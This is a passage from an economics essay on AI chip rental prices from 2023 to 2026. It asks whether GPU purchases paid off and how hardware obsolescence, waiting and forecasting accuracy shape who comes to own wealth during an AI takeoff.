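From late 2023 to October 2025, the composite fell by about 35% a year and the middle of the contract range by about 24%. Chips that improve by 49% a year make a given capability 33% cheaper each year. The composite therefore fell about as fast as the theory predicts, while the middle of the contract range fell more slowly.

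Contract rents then recovered, reaching $2.35 by March 2026, while the composite hardly moved. This may be because posted prices often lag contract prices, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) notes. Rents rose further in the autumn, though unevenly. An index from the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). By late November, H100 rents were nearly 60% higher than a year earlier, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). Jensen Huang had been wrong to predict in March 2025 that nobody would want Hopper chips such as the H100 once Blackwell was shipping in volume.

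Prices for the older A100 also recovered. The cloud company CoreWeave reported rising prices for A100s, H100s and H200s in early 2026, according to Zeoli. Amazon first rented out the A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. That probably overstates the decline, because it compares a list price with market prices. An A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, so its rent could keep falling at that rate for about six more years before an owner should scrap the chip.

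### Why old chips gained value while better ones were on sale

A better chip lowers the rent of an old one only if customers can get the better chip. Suppose a new chip does three times the work of an old one and rents for $6 an hour. The old chip can then rent for at most $2 an hour, leaving aside any difference in running costs. If the new chips sell out and customers bid their rent up to $9, the old chip can rent for $3, which is 50% more than before, even though it still does only a third of the work.

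SemiAnalysis describes a shortage of this kind in early 2026. AI agents and open-weight models had sharply increased demand for computing, and customers had booked all the new capacity due before August or September. Supply was also tighter than expected. Some types of memory cost four to five times as much as a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. As a result, some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. AI developers also renewed the contracts on their old H100s, which kept those chips off the market.

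While servers are getting more expensive without getting faster, a given sum buys less capability over time, so g is negative. Old chips then gain value. An investor who waited in 2025 for cheaper computing would have found both buying and renting more expensive in early 2026.

Software also helped old chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that completing a task with the cheapest suitable open-weight model costs about a fifth as much as with a comparable closed model, and argues that demand for such models keeps older chips useful. Ornn runs a market for computing, so it has an interest in that conclusion. According to SemiAnalysis, H100s could also offer the best training performance per dollar, even where the newest machines were better at running large models.

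Better software can raise or lower chip rents, because each chip produces more tokens but the added supply lowers their price. Suppose a new program lets every chip produce twice as many tokens. If a 1% price cut raises demand by 2%, the price has to fall by 29% for customers to buy them all, and each chip earns 41% more. If a 1% cut raises demand by 0.5%, the price has to fall by 75%, and each chip earns half as much. The rents of early 2026 suggest that demand was responding strongly to lower prices, though the shortage of new chips would have raised rents in any case.

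Some analysts attributed the high chip rents of November 2026 to tight credit, 星島日報 reported. Companies that cannot borrow to buy new chips may have to rent old ones instead.

### Falling rents in November 2026

In *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (15 November 2026), Duprey treated the rents on older chips as evidence against Burry's warning. Within two weeks, there were reports that rents on the newest chips were falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that multi-year contract rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30% to 40% in a few weeks. Burry commented that if this was true, the fall had only just begun.

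SpaceX, which both uses and rents out chips, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10–12, as 钛媒体 reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Small customers then paid roughly the same as large ones such as Anthropic and Google. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100. SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate.

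Other figures show a smaller decline. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300, the most advanced Blackwell chips, fell by 10% in November, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most contract lengths, it was the first monthly fall on record. Rents for B200s without commitment fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, but by a different measure, B200 rents rose by 4.7% in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). H100 and H200 rents also rose that week, so the fall had not clearly reached the older chips.

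Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that only groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while large clusters with fast connections were still getting more expensive. SpaceX rents out chips, so Musk has an interest in high rents, but the company was also trying to rent GB300s from others, provided they were already running.

Much of the fall in prices seems to have come from new supply. 华尔街见闻 lists more than 600 megawatts of capacity from Nvidia's partners, a 3-gigawatt expansion by SpaceX, and about 300 megawatts that had served foreign customers until a new American export rule. For most of 2026, nearly all new chips had gone into five-year contracts, so the prices of shorter contracts were based on only a few deals. Part of the drop may mean that there were again enough short-term deals to set a realistic price.

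Demand may have weakened as well. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) attributes some of the fall in rental prices to delays in building data centres and more expensive loans, which reduced AI companies' demand for chips. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* suggests that some AI companies had committed to more computing than they could use.

### Did an H100 bought in 2023 pay?

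Zeoli's H100 cost $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. It earned $32,500 in its first year, when it was rented out 70% of the time at the spot rates of the day and cost $0.40 an hour to run. With interest at 5%, wear at 1% and g at 40%, the threshold is 46%, so the chip was well worth buying at a yield of 81%.

As with the two firms that had $10 million each, the figure for the whole year is lower than the threshold. The $40,000 would have grown to about $42,050 after a year in the bank, and capability equal to that of the slightly worn chip would by then have cost about $26,550. The chip therefore had to earn the difference, $15,500, and it earned $32,500. If the owner had spent those earnings on new equipment at the end of the year, the firm would have had the equivalent of 2.2 of the original chips, including the one it already owned, compared with 1.6 for a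 firm that waited.

The result depends heavily on which rent the owner received. Using the composite index gives roughly Zeoli's first-year figure, but SemiAnalysis notes that most rentals, by value, are under contract. In late 2023, the midpoint of the range for one-year contracts was about $2.98 an hour.

| Rent in the first year | Share of the year rented | Net rent | Share of purchase price |
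|---|---|---|---|
| Spot rates (Zeoli) | 70% | $32,500 | 81% |
| One-year contract | 100% | $22,600 | 56% |
| One-year contract | 70% | $15,800 | 39% |
| Needed to match waiting | – | $15,500 | 39% |

A customer who reserves a chip for a year normally pays for every hour, so 56% is probably the fairer figure for a contract. An owner who had contracts for only 70% of the year would have done no better than a firm that waited. These comparisons use the average rate of improvement since 2023. Chips improved very little before mid-2024, so early buyers' chips fell behind newer ones more slowly in the first year than the table shows, and faster when Blackwell arrived.

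### Buying just before rents fall

Spot rents fell by more than half in the two years after the 2023 buyer's purchase, and the chip's yearly earnings dropped from $32,500 to $17,800 and then $14,700. But the first year's rents covered four-fifths of the price, and the chip paid for itself in about 17 months.

A firm that paid the same $40,000 a year later had a much smaller margin. It would have earned $17,800 in its first year, or about 44% of the price, compared with the 39% it needed. By October 2025, a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour would have brought in $11,400, or 28% of the price, even with the chip rented all year. At that rent, an H100 was worth buying only if it cost less than about $29,000. A firm that followed the rule would have turned down a more expensive chip before contract rents rose by 38% in five months, an increase few had predicted.

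Blackwell chips had higher yields in late 2026. The rack of 72 described earlier cost $4.5 million, or $62,500 a chip, in October 2025. Each chip would earn about $89,000 after running costs if rented for 70% of the year at SpaceX's old price of $15 an hour. At the new price of $10, it would earn about $59,000, still 94% of its purchase price. An owner who had bought a year before the cut could therefore lose a third of the rent and remain far above the threshold.

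Someone who bought at the height of the shortage is more exposed. If the whole cost had risen as much as the resale price of a B200, each chip would have cost almost $99,000. The cut from $15 to $10 would then reduce the yield from 90% to 59%. A 59% yield is enough only if rents fall by no more than about 41% a year from then on, and The Information reported a fall of nearly that size within weeks. Debt would make this worse, since lenders usually want chip-backed loans to be repaid within three to five years.

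Many owners had passed this risk on to their tenants. A cloud company that signed a five-year contract in October 2026 keeps its rent when market rents fall, as long as the tenant can keep paying. Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless, said it had rented Blackwell chips for three to five years at 20% below October's average rent, according to 财联社. A competitor that signed at October's average will pay a quarter more for the same chips until its contract ends.

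## What obsolescence does to selection during an AI takeoff

Someone who buys AI chips just before their rental prices fall can lose much of the money within a few years. Whether that loss still matters decades later depends on whether it grows over time, as the effect of a difference in growth rates does. The leading argument about who will own an automated economy is about saving and leaves out obsolescence almost entirely.

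### The claim that the biggest savers end up with nearly everything

Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the start or to their heirs, especially those who save the most. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would level off, though at a higher level than any country has recorded. But some people always save more than others, and when capital no longer needs workers, nothing stops their share of wealth from rising.

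The winners also have to commit their heirs to saving and take the right amount of risk. Trammell and Patel define the right amount by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. This gives the highest typical growth rate, not the highest average outcome. Suppose a machine has an even chance each year of doubling its owner's money or of losing 60% of it because something better appears. The average gain is 20%, but an owner who puts everything into such machines every year typically loses about 11% a year, while one who puts in a third each year and keeps the rest in cash typically gains about 3%. So on this argument, the people who come to own everything would not put all their wealth into machines.

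Obsolescence appears in the essay only in a passage on taxes and plays no part in the argument about who ends up rich. When technology improves faster, old machines lose value sooner, so their owners can leave a high-tax country by building the replacements elsewhere. AI chips depreciate at 30% a year, according to a footnote.

Trammell took the claim further in a 2026 conversation with Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Patel published it as *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*. Trammell said that some people never feel they have enough capital, perhaps because they want to explore the universe. They will save more than people who tire of accumulating capital, he argued, and will own most of the wealth in the long run. Imas objected that people rarely want wealth for its own sake, and that the great industrialists ended up building libraries. Trammell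 replied that there have always been some people who do want wealth for its own sake, but their heirs or foundations spent the money.

This conversation comes closer to discussing obsolescence. Trammell imagined an economy in which one robot can turn into 100 within a year, a return of roughly 10,000% measured in robots. If the price of a robot falls by 99% over the same year, the owner can buy no more food or theatre tickets than before. But Trammell used the example to explain interest rates, and did not discuss what it means for someone who could have waited to buy the robots.

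Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models the race to be rich before the technology arrives. On the day AI replaces all workers, each household receives a share of the AI labour in proportion to

(k/K)^λ

where k is the household's capital and K is the average. If λ is 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour, and a higher λ favours the rich more strongly. The prospect leads households to save about 80% of output at first, and pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with 3% if wealth did not affect the shares. Since all the households are identical, nobody gets ahead.

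Nothing becomes obsolete in Maresca's model. It has one kind of capital, which wears out at 2.5% a year, and each household keeps its share of AI labour permanently. The model also rules out waiting by assumption, because only capital counts towards a household's share of AI labour. A household that had lent out all its money when AI arrived would get none.

### What a constant rate of depreciation leaves out

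Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, gives computing hardware its own depreciation rate. The stock of hardware, Q, changes each year by

I·H − 0.3·Q

where I is effective spending on new hardware and H is the computing that a dollar buys. Embodied progress raises H, which affects only new purchases, while disembodied progress raises the output of the whole stock.

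The 30% rate measures physical breakdowns. Trammell and Patel's footnote cites a 2020 study by Ostrouchov and colleagues, which followed 18,688 chips in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and found that they lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. The rate for more recent AI chips appears to be far lower, at roughly 1% a year.

*GATE* describes the 30% annual rate as covering obsolescence too, but the equation removes working capacity, which obsolescence does not. At that rate, only 22% of today's chips would still be running in five years, compared with 95% at a rate of 1%. If the true rate is near 1%, the model greatly understates how much computing old chips still provide.

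A chip loses value to its owner at the rate of decay plus the growth rate of H, which *GATE* starts at 27.5% a year. If AI speeds up chip research, H grows faster and every existing chip loses value faster, even though the 0.3 in the equation stays the same. A model that subtracts one fixed rate from everyone's return misses this acceleration. In such a model, all investors lose the same fraction every year no matter when they bought, so only differences in saving can make their results differ. *GATE* could not show a difference between early and late buyers either, because a single planner makes every investment decision for one representative household.

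### Consuming, waiting and building

To "reinvest" a return rather than consume it can mean either lending it out until better machines appear or buying machines with it immediately. The argument that savers win does not show which is better.

Three investors each have $1 million, which they can lend or use to build the machines from the earlier example. The machines lose 65% of their value a year to decay and progress combined. For the first three years they yield 50% a year, so building loses 15% a year, while lending earns 5%. Then a boom raises the yield to 100%, and building earns 35% a year for the next ten years. All rates are continuously compounded. The early builder builds throughout. The waiter lends for three years and then builds. The spender makes the same investments as the waiter but consumes half of all returns.

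| | Waiter | Early builder | Spender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth after 3 years | $1.16 million | $0.64 million | $1.08 million |
| Wealth after 13 years | $38 million | $21 million | $6 million |
| Share of the three fortunes after 13 years | 58% | 32% | 9% |
| Wealth after 23 years, if the boom lasts | $1,274 million | $699 million | $36 million |
| Share of the three fortunes after 23 years | 63% | 35% | 2% |

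The early builder loses more than a third of the original money, but overtakes the spender three years into the boom. Bad timing reduces wealth by a fixed factor, so the waiter has 1.8 times as much as the early builder both when the boom starts and 20 years later. The loss from a lower saving rate grows every year. The waiter has 8% more than the spender when the boom starts, 6 times as much after ten years, and 36 times as much after twenty.

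By year 13, building too early has cost the builder about as much as consuming a sixth of all returns would have. If the 13-year cycle kept repeating, the early builder's wealth would grow 4.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the waiter's, and the spender's would grow 14 points more slowly.

It is just as easy to wait too long. An investor who keeps lending at 5% while others earn 35% falls behind by 30 percentage points a year, so noticing the boom two years late wipes out the whole advantage of waiting. The loss would be smaller if the boom also raised interest rates.

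Fast obsolescence also makes it easy to consume too much without noticing. During the boom, a million dollars' worth of machines brings in rent at a rate of $1 million a year, but the owner has to reinvest $650,000 of that to stay as rich as before. The spender consumes half of the remaining $350,000. An owner who instead consumed half the rent would get 15% poorer every year. The difference between rent and profit is much smaller for office buildings, which lose value slowly.

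In Maresca's model, the date AI arrives can magnify a timing error. Suppose AI arrives at the end of year three. If loans count along with capital towards a household's share of AI labour, the waiter gets 1.8 times as much as the early builder when λ is 1, and 3.3 times as much when λ is 2. If only capital counts, as Maresca assumes, the early builder gets a share and the waiter gets nothing.

### When forecasting obsolescence pays

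The builder who waited did better than the one who built early by knowing when machines would be worth buying. Economists have studied whether markets reward that kind of knowledge. In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved that an investor can end up with all the wealth in a market by saving at least as large a share of wealth as anyone else and dividing it among assets according to their true chances of paying off. They recount this result in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007).

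Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that a new generation of machines makes the old ones obsolete. One investor knows this, and another puts the chance at 10%. They start with equal wealth, save the same share of it and can bet with each other. A claim that pays $1 if the new generation arrives will cost 20 cents, the average of their two beliefs, and a claim that pays $1 if it doesn't will cost 80 cents. The accurate investor puts 30% of the money on arrival and 70% against. If the new machines arrive, each dollar becomes $1.50 for the accurate investor and 50 cents for the other. If they don't, each dollar becomes 88 cents for the accurate investor and $1.13 for the other.

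The accurate investor loses a little in most years and gains a lot in a few. If the new generation arrives in six years out of 20, the accurate investor ends up with about 22 times as much as the other investor. But selection is slow and depends on luck. After ten years the accurate investor still has a 15% chance of being behind, and a takeoff may be over by then.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the analysis to people who plan their consumption over a lifetime. If they can bet on every possible event, and the economy does not grow without limit, only patience and accuracy determine who survives. Attitudes to risk, which matter a great deal for Trammell and Patel, drop out. For an event with true probability p that an investor puts at q, the investor's survival index is

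ln β − [p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

where β measures patience and, in the simplest case, equals the share of wealth that the investor keeps invested each year. Anyone whose index is below the highest eventually has almost nothing.

The term in square brackets is the cost of a wrong forecast. When the truth is 30%, an investor who believes 10% loses 15% a year, while one who believes 25% loses only 0.6%. Small errors do little harm, but a large one can matter more than a difference in saving. The accurate investor could consume 16% of their wealth every year and still keep pace with a rival who consumed 2% but believed 10%. Obsolescence can help a spender only if their forecast is more accurate than their rivals'.

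The skill may not stay scarce. Trammell and Patel expect AI advisers to make most investment decisions, so that anyone with the same budget can buy the same advice. If every adviser makes the same forecast, errors in that forecast no longer move wealth between clients. Selection also doesn't make forecasts correct. If everyone is wrong, the investor closest to the truth ends up with the money, and prices come to reflect that investor's mistaken beliefs.

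When growth is rapid, another trait can outweigh forecasting accuracy. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley show that in a growing economy the survival index also depends on η, which measures how quickly an investor tires of extra consumption. The index falls by η times the growth rate. Suppose one investor has an η of 1 and another has 1.45, the value *GATE* assumes. If the economy grows at 2% a year, the second investor's index is lower by less than one percentage point a year. At 30% a year, the productivity growth Maresca assumes after AI arrives, the gap is 13.5 points, almost as large as the effect of the forecasting error in the example. This supports Trammell's argument that people who never have enough will win, and suggests that a takeoff would favour them much more strongly than ordinary growth does.

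### Investors who have nowhere to wait

Hardly any market lets investors bet directly on when a machine will become obsolete, and without such markets, investors with accurate beliefs may lose out. Blume and Easley give examples in which overoptimistic buyers push an asset's price so high that better-informed people see little point in saving, consume more and eventually disappear from the market. They also cite a model by Beker and Chattopadhyay in which the only assets are money and one risky asset. In that model, a patient investor with correct beliefs can still be driven out.

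The waiter in the earlier example avoided this fate by continuing to save at a low return instead of buying machines. The interest hardly mattered, because a waiter who kept cash in a drawer for three years would still have ended up with $33 million. A company whose investors insist that it spend all its income on computing cannot save instead, and must build at whatever yield is available.

AI-run firms might be in this position. Patel suggested in the conversation with Imas that selection would favour firms and AI systems that grow, and that their demand for resources such as computing would probably be unlimited. But a firm that spends every dollar on chips as soon as it receives it is an early builder. Among firms that pay nothing out, those that can lend or buy shares in other companies as well as buy chips should outgrow it.

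Whether AI systems will be able to own assets is partly a legal question. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but thought it absurd to assume that humans would keep owning the capital. He argued that if AI systems can own property, those instructed to seek the best returns will end up with all of it. If they can't, it is hard to see how they would do business. The savers who end up owning the economy might therefore be AI systems or AI-run firms, and those that could hold financial assets would have the advantage of being able to wait.

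A firm also needs reserves to survive its mistakes. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm which maximises the expected value of its dividends will almost certainly go bankrupt eventually. It pays out everything above a certain level, and a long enough run of losses will eventually use up the rest. Suppose that one generation of machines in three is bad, that three bad ones in a row ruin the firm, and that a good one restores its reserves. The firm will last 39 generations on average. That is 78 years if a new generation arrives every two years, but less than ten years if one arrives every three months, as might happen in a takeoff. Firms that keep more of their earnings than their shareholders would like should be more likely to survive.

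However, not everyone can wait at once. Those who wait can earn interest only if someone else borrows their money to build or consume. If the borrower is an early builder whose machines lose value faster than expected, the lender may not be repaid.

Investors who waited would also drive up each other's costs when they started to build. *GATE* assumes that new computing costs more per unit when society adds it quickly. At its default settings, adding 10% to the world's computing stock in a year costs a third more per unit than adding it slowly, and doubling the stock in a year costs ten times as much per unit. The example assumed that the investor who waited could buy at the normal price on the first day of the boom. That is reasonable for one investor with $1 million, but if most of the world's savings were waiting for the same day, much of the gain would go to chipmakers and to those who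 already owned machines.

### Growth that speeds up, and progress that only builders can use

If returns during the boom rise at the same rate for everyone, the waiter keeps the same lead over the early builder, but the penalty for starting late grows. When building earns 65% instead of 35%, a single year of lending at 5% cancels the lead.

The result is different if an investor's rate of growth depends on their wealth. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to earn higher returns, because some investments have fixed costs and the fastest-growing firms are often closed to small investors. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Suppose a fortune of $1 million grows at 35% a year during the boom, and one ten times as large grows about a quarter faster. The lead of the investor who waited over the one who built early then rises from 1.8-fold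 at the start of the boom to 2.5-fold after ten years and almost 7-fold after twenty. An early loss also lowers the investor's later rate of growth, so the gap widens instead of staying at a fixed ratio.

Learning by doing can also help the early builder recover. If experience lets the early builder earn 45% a year during the boom while the waiter earns 35%, the builder catches up in six years and finishes with $57 million to the waiter's $38 million. But if the experience stays useful for only two years, the builder recovers a third of the gap.

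An investor who missed the chance to learn may still be able to buy shares in the firms that took it, but it is difficult to know which firms those are. Patel pointed out that the Rockefellers' heirs might be trillionaires if their money had grown as fast as the economy, but that before index funds it was very hard to invest in the whole economy. Most of the value that American companies create today comes from a part of the economy that was very small a century ago, and a family that did not invest in that part would have fallen behind even if it had saved everything.

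An index fund solves this problem only for companies it can buy. When a new private firm takes customers from listed ones, the fund's holdings lose value and the gain goes to the founders and their private backers. Trammell was not very worried, because well under 20% of the market value of sizeable American companies is private. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to list their shares soon. If they do, an investor could wait and buy the winners later, though at a price that already reflected their success.

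### Land, energy and places in orbit

Some assets do not become obsolete, because nobody can build a better version. Faster chips do not change how much sunlight a field receives or create more places to put a satellite. Forethought, a research organisation, lists scarce orbital slots among the advantages of being first to industrialise the solar system. The buyer's threshold for such assets does not include g, so falling technology prices are no reason to wait.

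Owning natural resources could also make people wealthier without any saving. Natural resources currently earn about 5% of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel, so someone who owns 1% of them receives 0.05% of world income. If the resource share rose to 50%, the same person would receive 0.5%, even if they had spent all the rent they earned in the meantime.

Trammell and Patel presume that the resource share will eventually approach 100%, when technology has stopped improving and robot factories and solar panels cover the planet. But they expect the share to stay low for a long time before that. *GATE*'s default assumption is similar, giving no weight in output to factors that nobody can produce more of, though users can change this.

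Anyone who buys land early also has to predict which land will be useful. The price of a typical American house, about $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the house's value comes from the building and, in cities, from being close to other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less in an automated economy, while empty land might become much more valuable for solar panels and factories.

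Whether to buy land before a takeoff depends on future interest rates as well as future rents. If the interest rate is r and rent grows at rate h, land is worth its yearly rent divided by r − h. With interest at 5% and rents growing at 2%, that is about 33 times the rent. If a takeoff raises rent growth to 30% and interest to 35%, the land is worth only 20 times its rent, so its price immediately falls by 40%. An investor who waited for that fall would get more land for the same money. If interest rose only to 32%, the price would instead rise by half.

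Energy could become scarce in a way that favours the owners of sites over the owners of machines. *GATE* limits the world's usable computing because of the heat it gives off, assuming that computing can use at most 1% of the energy the Earth radiates each year. Near such a limit, the right to give off heat would be the valuable asset. Someone who had bought it early could rent it to whoever had the most efficient machines, and would not need to replace anything when better machines appeared.

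### When technology stops improving

Waiting for better machines gains nothing once the machines stop improving. Physics limits how far computing hardware can improve, just as the speed of light limits starships. *GATE* puts the maximum at 100,000 times the computing per dollar available at the start of 2025, with a hundredfold uncertainty either way. As hardware approaches this limit, its rate of improvement falls in proportion to the distance remaining on a logarithmic scale. Hardware that provides 1,000 times the computing per dollar is three-fifths of the way to the limit on that scale, so it improves at 40% of the rate that research would otherwise produce.

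If g, the annual rate at which research improves chips, started at 27.5% without a takeoff, it would halve about every 29 years. If a takeoff made research ten times as productive, g would start at 275% and halve about every three years. The total improvement would be the same in both cases, but a faster takeoff would make early machines obsolete sooner and bring forward the date after which machines keep their value.

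An investor who keeps waiting out of habit once progress plateaus can lose everything they gained by waiting earlier. With 5% interest, 1% decay and a g of 27.5%, machines have to yield 33.5% to be worth buying. At the plateau, they have to yield only 6%. Machines that yield 20% would lose their buyer money in the first case, but at the plateau they would let the buyer's wealth grow at 19% a year, compared with 5% for a lender. An investor who kept lending at the plateau would lose the lead from the earlier example in just over four years.

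Competition would eventually bring such yields down to little more than the interest rate, unless land or energy ran out first and their owners took the difference. Once an economy had reached the technological limit and was using all its resources, investors would have no better machines to wait for and no new sites to claim. They could then gain a larger share mainly by buying assets from people who were selling them to pay for consumption.
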